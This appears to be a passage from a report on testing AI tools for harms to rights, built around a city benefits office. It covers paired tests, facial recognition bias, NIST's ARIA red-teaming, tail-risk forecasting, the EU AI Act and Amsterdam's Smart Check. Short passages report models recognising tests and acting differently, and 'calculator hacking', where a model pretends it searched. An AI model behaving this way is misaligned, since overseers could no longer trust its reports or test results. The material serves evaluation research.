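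Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap between groups after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When they asked the models what a set of identical applications was for, the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A candidate's position in the list had about as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured.

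This is fairly reassuring about how current models react to names. The city office should still run its paired test on rankings, because that is what its tool produces, and it should shuffle the order of the files.

A paired test can't address many of the office's concerns. Rickman had to remove notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because the cases would not have been comparable with the gender swapped. Gender may matter most in those files. Disability is even harder to test, because a disabled applicant's file often should rank differently. A paired test also can't detect a fault that affects every file in the same way. If the tool ignores everything after page eight, swapping names won't reveal the fault, even though it will disadvantage people with complicated illnesses.

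### Accuracy tests by group

To find that kind of fault, testers need cases with known answers, so they can count the errors for each group. Face recognition suits this method because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In December 2025, the UK government published such a test of the software police use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design and results.

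The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police custody images, balanced by ethnicity and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned somebody when the person was not in the database.

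| Threshold | Right person found (all groups) | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person who was not in the database was more than 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person who was not in it. The rate for white people is based on very few errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software finds 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and only 86.9% of Black people. A threshold that equalises one kind of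 error across groups can therefore leave another unequal.

A false match in a facial recognition search puts the person in the database at risk of becoming a suspect, so choosing the threshold for a match is a decision about rights. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

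That fall is much steeper than the laboratory's figures for finding the right person would suggest. Many of the lost matches may have been false, or the blurred images police often work with may score lower than the volunteers' mostly good photographs. The laboratory's test cannot show which explanation is right. The authorities would not tell the journalists which threshold was used, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

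The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. These checks may prevent most of the harm, and police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But the laboratory did not test the checks, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

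The government also commissioned the independent test late, in the winter of 2023, although police had used this version of the software since 2021. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

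The result applies only to the version the laboratory tested. The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The manufacturer told Biometric Update that upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The government has since bought a different product, which the laboratory tested before the police began using it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the new software can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups.

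The city office can use this design to count omitted disabilities separately for deaf applicants, second-language writers and others. Errors in urgency are harder to count because experienced case workers may disagree about which of two families should come first.

### Red-teaming for harms to rights

Paired tests and accuracy tests measure harms that have already been defined. Red-teaming can also uncover new ones, because people try to make the system misbehave and follow up whatever looks promising. They may check whether an image generator will produce a sexualised picture of a real person, or whether a chatbot reveals somebody's private details or responds harmfully to a child. For the city's tool, they might check whether a case worker can get it to judge an applicant's honesty or disclose another family's file. A single success shows that the harm is possible, but is weak evidence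 of how often it will happen in normal use.

Some of these harms are difficult to test for because the test itself could cause them. A tester who obtains a stranger's medical details has invaded that person's privacy, and in many countries creating a sexual image of a child is a crime whatever the purpose. Teams can instead test with invented people, adults who have consented, or a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

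NIST, the US standards agency, chose harmless tasks for its ARIA programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary needs, a stand-in for harms such as bias, and a travel planner state falsehoods confidently. The stand-ins make testing safe and cheap, but developers may guard plot twists much less carefully than medical records, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

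ARIA combines three kinds of testing. As NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) explains, model testing checks claimed capabilities, red-teaming puts the application under stress, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. In the pilot, model testing used a fixed list of prompts, and the field testers were people pursuing ordinary goals, such as planning a meal. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

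| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The differences within each row are informative, though NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other. Each kind of testing produced the worst score for one application. A developer who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner almost free of risk, and one who only watched ordinary users would have missed much of what was wrong with the meal planner. The scores illustrate the method better than they measure the products, because testers used only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and three for the television guide.

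Red-teamers recorded how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort they needed and whether success was obvious. They also described their strategy and any harm outside the assigned task. Nobody can compare teams' results without these records. Three harmful outputs in ten attempts suggest a much weaker system than three in 500, unless the second team was less skilled.

Results also depend on who judges them. NIST had annotators decide whether an application had broken its rules in a conversation. In the first set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in 111 cases, so 29% of the clear answers were yes. In a second set, which NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times, or 18% yes. The two sets may not cover the same conversations. In field testing, ordinary users' answers implied less risk than the annotators'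 for the meal planner, but more for the television guide.

These disagreements matter more when the harm is to a right. Readers differ on whether a summary is humiliating or a remark about a partner's illness is irrelevant. The city should therefore include former applicants and case workers in its red team, alongside engineers and a privacy lawyer, and have at least two people judge each output. NIST has continued to develop the approach and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, according to its list of publications.

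### What system cards report

Few cities can test a general-purpose model thoroughly, so providers and deployers rely partly on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. The safeguards chapter of one Anthropic card covers harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and election integrity. It also has a section on social bias that uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people.

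Such cards can include unfavorable results. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than other recent models did. It reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on child safety and bias.

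Anthropic largely dealt with the problems in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by changing the system prompt on its own website. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A provider that builds a benefits tool on the same model writes its own instructions, so it cannot assume that its tool has the same protection.

The safeguards chapter leaves large gaps for the city office, with no section on privacy, disabled people, or decisions about benefits, jobs or credit. Lukk points out that established fairness benchmarks, including the one in Anthropic's card, mostly measure stereotypes and not who receives money or opportunities. A model could avoid every stereotype in the benchmark and still describe a woman's illness too vaguely for her to get help. Anthropic cannot test every use of its models, so even a good system card does not replace a test of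 the finished tool.

### Whether a passed test shows that a right is respected

Defenders of testing can point out that people discriminate too. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US firms in which applicants with white-sounding names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a gap no single applicant could have noticed. An office can run 10,000 paired files through a model in a day, but could never do the same with its case workers. A carefully designed test can also show how large a gap might remain. Vohra and Ravikiran ran additional hiring tests and could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four for candidates with Black-sounding names. An office that ignores such evidence because it is incomplete will have to rely on impressions, which are less reliable.

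Sceptics reply that a pass covers only what the testers tried. Vohra and Ravikiran write, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests". The models that Karvonen and Marks examined would have passed a simple test but failed a realistic one. An average gap of zero can also hide a serious wrong to one person, who has a right to equal treatment regardless of what happens to others. The Dutch judgment on SyRI showed that a system can also be unlawful for reasons unrelated to its error rate.

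The sceptics are right that a passed test is limited evidence, but this is no reason to test less, because a failed test is usually stronger evidence. If the tool omits disabilities from one summary in ten, the office knows enough to stop. If it omits none from 500, the office has learned only that this version worked on those files. The office should record the model version, the instructions, the groups it tested and the smallest gap the test could detect, so that it can repeat the test after an update.

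## What test results reveal about behaviour at scale

Suppose the city office runs its tool on 1,000 old applications, and staff compare every summary with the file and find no decisive fact missing. This result suggests that the tool probably omits a decisive fact in fewer than about 3 files in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the tool never does. With 50,000 applications a year, the tool could still omit a decisive fact for up to about 150 people.

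### How much a clean test rules out

Let p be the unknown chance that the tool fails on a randomly chosen file. It then gets one file right with a chance of 1 − p, and n independent files right with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

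This value is the 95% upper limit, because any higher failure rate would make the clean result even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Applicants affected per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 10 |

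The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. Drug safety specialists use it when no trial participant has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups by age and gender.

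The real failure rate may be far below the 0.3% limit, since a perfect tool would also pass 1,000 tests. The office should treat the figure of 150 people as a possibility it has not ruled out, rather than a forecast, and ask whether it could cope if that many were affected.

Even this conclusion depends on how the office ran the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the office's checkers notice only half of all omissions, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 300 people. The tests must also be independent. Ten summaries of each of 100 files make 1,000 results, but a fault that only an unusual file triggers has had just 100 chances to appear.

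### Small groups get the weakest evidence

Suppose 2% of applicants write in a second language. A random sample of 1,000 files will contain about 20 of theirs. If every summary in the sample is clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for this group is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The tool could be failing 140 of the 1,000 second-language applicants each year. The limit for everyone else is 0.3%, about 45 times lower.

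The uncertainty is even greater for the 200 deaf applicants. The sample would include about four of their files, and four clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 53%, or 105 people. It may include no deaf applicants who write in a second language. Many of the people a rights assessment should worry about most belong to similarly small groups, so testing in proportion to the population gives them the least protection.

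Good results on the 980 other files are poor evidence that the tool will handle these 20 without discrimination, because that inference assumes the tool treats the groups alike, which is what the office is trying to find out. The same inference is reasonable for a fault such as a crash, which has little to do with who the applicant is.

Showing that a group fares worse than others can be harder than limiting its failure rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before a standard significance test can detect a disadvantage. If a system refuses 30% of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least six of them are refused. If the system refuses 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. In a smaller group, the test could not detect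 a disadvantage even if everyone were refused.

Real datasets often include too few people per group to reliably detect differences in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' health risks, found in simulations that even 8,000 people per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

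Statistical caution can work against small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. This stops developers from correcting differences that are only noise, but a tiny group can score zero because of its size. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring software go further: an auditor may leave a group out of the main calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data (NYC DCWP, 2023).

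The office can learn much more about smaller groups by choosing test files by group instead of purely at random. If 300 files from second-language writers show no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate falls from 14% to 1%, or 10 people a year. The office could also test last year's files from all 200 deaf applicants. It must then give these extra files less weight when it estimates the failure rate for all applicants. However, the office may not know who is deaf or who is writing in a second language, and recording this for everyone would interfere with privacy. It could ask for volunteers through disability organisations, although people who volunteer may write clearer applications than those who don't.

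For the smallest groups, no practical number of tests will establish the failure rate. The office then has to rely on other evidence, such as a close reading of each file and conversations with the applicants, or on a safeguard that works whatever the rate is.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

A test result is more informative if the office measures how close the tool came to failing. Language models usually produce their answers partly at random, so a file that gets a good summary today may get a bad one tomorrow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. This is a small model from 2024,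 but testing with single answers can miss failures in the same way for any system that answers partly at random.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to predict failures in much larger numbers of uses. They drew on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Applied to the city's tool, the method works as follows:

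1. For each test file, the office estimates the chance p that a summary omits a decisive fact, for instance by generating several hundred summaries. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier file.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and works out S(ψ), the share of all files that score above each of them. In this top range, the logarithm of S is often close to a straight line, so the office fits ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
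4. It extends the line. The score that one file in n exceeds has S = 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. The office converts this back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Here is a simplified example with two measured points instead of ten, for which a is about −5.36 and b about −12.8.

| Riskiest file in | Score ψ | Chance of omission | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
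| 1,000 | −1.10 | 5% | Test |
| 10,000 | −0.67 | 14% | Forecast |
| 50,000 | −0.37 | 24% | Forecast |

An office that had generated only one summary per file might well have seen no failures. According to the forecast, next year's applications will probably include one that the tool gets wrong about a quarter of the time, though nobody can tell from the forecast whose application it will be.

Small risks also add up across files. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) values, where p is each file's chance of failure. If each of 50,000 files in a year had a one-in-100,000 chance of a disastrous summary, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39%.

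Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores instead of the highest. Forecasts with errors this large can still be useful because many of the probabilities were tiny, and knowing that a risk is nearer one in a thousand than one in a billion can change a decision.

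Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note that the forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Jones and colleagues had generated their requests with a language model, which may have made them more uniform than what real people type. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, which used models far smaller than the leading ones.

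Other methods estimate small probabilities directly. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which failures are common, and then corrected for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched through artificially generated prompts for increasingly severe failures, but warned that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the failures happen in real use.

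None of these studies measured harm to a right such as equal treatment. Counting offensive words is easy to automate, but deciding whether a summary omitted a decisive fact takes judgement. Several hundred summaries of each of 1,000 files would be far too many for case workers to read. The provider is better placed to assess them, perhaps using a second model as the judge, but it would have to check that model's error rate.

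### When real use differs from the test

The zero-failure limit and the forecast both assume that real cases come from the same population as the test cases and that the system does not change. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long.

Test files may differ from real ones because staff picked complete, legible applications, or because a new benefit attracts different people. In Amsterdam, a welfare algorithm showed the opposite bias in its pilot from the one it had shown in tests. More tests of the same kind would not help, because if the sample contains no handwritten forms, even 15,000 clean results give almost no evidence of how the system handles such forms.

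People also adapt to the system. Once advice centres learn that the word "eviction" moves a file up the ranking, they will use it in every application they help to write, and people who apply without an adviser will fall behind. Case workers read fewer files in full after they have seen no mistakes for months. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes.

An update can make test results obsolete, since 1,000 clean tests of one version are weak evidence about the next. Behaviour may also change without a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

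Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It may be more careful, which makes the results look too good, or it may take risks because it infers that nobody can get hurt. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as the more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings in both directions. The office can reduce the problem with little effort by testing with real files in their usual format, mixed in with ordinary work.

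### Testing on real past conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had had with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast misbehaviour after release, then compared the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

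In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from technical differences between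 the replay system and the real product. The researchers calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outsiders can make similar forecasts with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For misbehaviour that mostly arises when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

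For the city, these studies are better evidence about the method than about its own tool. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, companies that build products on the model, and conversations with attached files, so their study doesn't cover the ways a benefits office would use the model. Sheahan and Carroll's categories include hate and harassment, but not unequal treatment or the disclosure of private information. The method can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations.

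The office could still copy the idea by running a random sample of last year's applications through the tool, with the same scanner and instructions that case workers will use. The files contain details of people's health and families, so the office needs a legal basis to use them for testing and should remove names and addresses first. It cannot remove every identifying detail, because a detail that makes an applicant recognisable, such as an unusual illness, may be the one the tool omits.

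### What an honest test report should state

Testers who report "no failures found" should also explain how they chose the cases, how many came from each group, and how well the checkers could spot a failure, because readers need this to judge the result. They should then give the upper limit on failures for each group as a number of people. A manager who reads "up to 150 applicants a year" is more likely to ask what would happen to those applicants than one who reads "a failure rate below 0.3%".

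Test reports should still include groups that were too small to test properly. Even New York's lenient rules require the published summary to justify leaving a group out of the analysis and to give that group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, according to the National Law Review.

The report should also avoid presenting a borderline result as a plain pass. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness tests on the same models with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the calculations. Of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, 6 switched between pass and fail. None of the other 43 switched. Readers who see the margin of error can tell whether a result is borderline.

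For the city's tool, the core of an honest report might read:

> The office tested version 4.2 of the tool on 1,000 files drawn at random from last year's applications. It added 280 files from people writing in a second language, to bring that group to 300. Two case workers compared every summary with its file and found none that left out a disability or an eviction notice. In an earlier trial, they had caught 45 of 50 omissions that a colleague had planted. Given that they may have overlooked some omissions, the tool could still leave out one of these facts for up to about 170 of 50,000 applicants a year, including up to 11 of the 1,000 who write in a second language. The sample contained only four files from deaf applicants, too few to estimate how often the tool makes such omissions for this group, so a case worker will read every deaf applicant's application in full. The office did not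 test handwritten forms and will not use the tool on them. These results do not apply to any later version.

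## Trials in real conditions before full use

Testing the tool on old files shows the city office little about how hurried case workers will use its summaries or how applicants will react to them. The office can find out by using the tool, but by then the tool may be hard to give up. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but do not know what its effects will be, and by the time they know, it is so embedded in their work that changing it is slow and expensive.

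A pilot, in which the office uses the tool on a limited number of real cases, can reveal some harms while changes are still easy. The office can drop the urgency ranking at no cost before it signs the contract, but it won't yet know whether the ranking makes people who write in a second language wait longer. By the time it knows, two years after launch, it may no longer have the staff who used to sort files by hand. Pilots work best for harms that appear quickly. Three months may be enough to notice that case workers have stopped opening files, but not that people in one neighbourhood are gradually giving up on applying. A pilot also makes the tool harder to abandon, because staff get used to it and managers want to justify the spending. The office should therefore decide beforehand which results would end the pilot.

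### Testing on real people under the AI Act

The AI Act gives providers two ways to try a high-risk system on real people before releasing it. They can run their own test under Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. They can also join a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises the work. Providers cannot avoid the rules by describing a trial as research, because the Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

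activeMind.legal's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions for tests outside a sandbox. Several of them protect the people involved:

- The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission.
- The test lasts no longer than six months. The provider can add another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
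- The people on whom the provider tests the system give informed consent first. They can withdraw at any time, without a reason and without suffering for it, and have their data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and somebody can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- The provider reports any serious incident and takes immediate measures against the danger. Otherwise it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it.

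The Digital Omnibus widened the scope of these tests. Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* shows that providers can now use the procedure for many regulated products as well as the uses in Annex III. A new provision, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a*, lets member states allow similar tests for other products, such as vehicles.

Consent must be freely given and informed. activeMind.legal's *Article 61* requires the provider to tell people beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed. The provider must also give them a copy of their dated consent. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the data must be deleted afterwards.

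Free consent is hard to obtain in a benefits office. Someone who needs rent money by Friday may agree to whatever the office asks because she fears that refusing will count against her. Asking for consent can also bias the results, because if applicants who struggle with the language decline more often, the test will underrepresent the people most likely to get a bad summary. The provider should at least record who declines.

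Article 60 also has a gap that matters for most cities, because it covers only tests done before a system goes on the market or into service. If the city office buys a finished product and tries it on 1,000 applications, that probably counts as using the system, even if everyone calls it a pilot, so the time limit and the consent rule would not apply. From December 2027, the city would have to complete a FRIA first, but a FRIA does not give applicants the right to stay out of the pilot.

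### Regulatory sandboxes

In a sandbox, the provider and the regulator agree on a plan for developing and testing a system over a limited period. The plan may include tests on real people. The amended rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* require the regulator to help identify risks, particularly to fundamental rights. Any significant risk identified must be adequately reduced. If that is impossible, the regulator can suspend the test temporarily or permanently.

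In return, a provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaching the Act, although it remains liable for damage to other people. The authority also writes an exit report on the results, and the bodies that later check the system must take it "positively into account". The public can read the report only if the provider and the authority both agree, so another city planning to buy the same tool may never see it.

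Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest, such as better public services. However, this processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people in the data, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls "particularly challenging". The city's supplier could rely on this rule to improve its summaries using last year's applications, but not to run a trial that determines whose money arrives first.

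Few sandboxes exist so far. Every member state was due to have one running by 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). This was presumably Spain's. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) also gives Spain's as the only one, based on a count from August 2025. Counts vary with what people regard as a sandbox, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already described Denmark's as operational.

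Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the government announced in June 2026 that it had concluded. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) describes three phases: participants learned about their legal duties, adapted their systems and verified that they complied. This sounds more like legal coaching than a trial on live cases. The sandbox helped the Spanish authority write guidelines for other companies, but it is weak evidence that sandboxes reveal harms to rights.

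Sandboxes may also differ in strictness. Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that providers might deliberately pick a lenient one. The European Commission's *Article 58* is meant to address this by requiring the Commission to adopt common rules, which it published in draft in December 2025. The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of every kind, not only those for AI.

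### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested an AI system on real welfare applicants in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The system, Smart Check, predicted which applications were worth investigating. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' analyses on data it could not legally share. The trial is therefore unusually well documented, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

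Case workers in Amsterdam screen every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

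The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Investigators had judged subjectively what was worth investigating, so the model could learn their prejudices. Also, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas case workers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

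Amsterdam did most of what the methods in the earlier sections recommend. Before the pilot, it carried out a DPIA and the Dutch FRAIA assessment (IAMA in Dutch), according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

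The city went ahead with what it called a pre-pilot, running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its case workers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The case workers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

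### Four measures of fairness

Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on how one measures unfairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures from the same results. In this table, a flag is wrong if the application turned out not to be worth investigating.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
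| False positive share | What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A city that wanted to defend the model could have published only that last number without saying anything false.

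No amount of engineering could have made all four measures equal, because the groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group whose applications really are worth investigating. The figures above imply base rates of 47.0% for Dutch and 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants, which leaves 53.0% and 40.3% with nothing to investigate. Two of the measures are linked through these shares:

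false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate.

For Dutch applicants, the false positive share is 25.86% × 53.0% ≈ 13.7%. Suppose the city adjusted the model until it wrongly flagged 15% of each group. The false positive rate would then be 15 / 53.0, or about 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15 / 40.3, or about 37%, for non-Dutch applicants. If the city made these rates equal instead, the false positive shares would differ. Both measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are the same or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

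The false discovery rate depends on a second equation:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate.

If the model wrongly flags 15% of each group but flags more non-Dutch people overall, flags on Dutch people will still be wrong more often. The city could avoid this by flagging the same share of each group, but the gap of 28% to 37% would remain.

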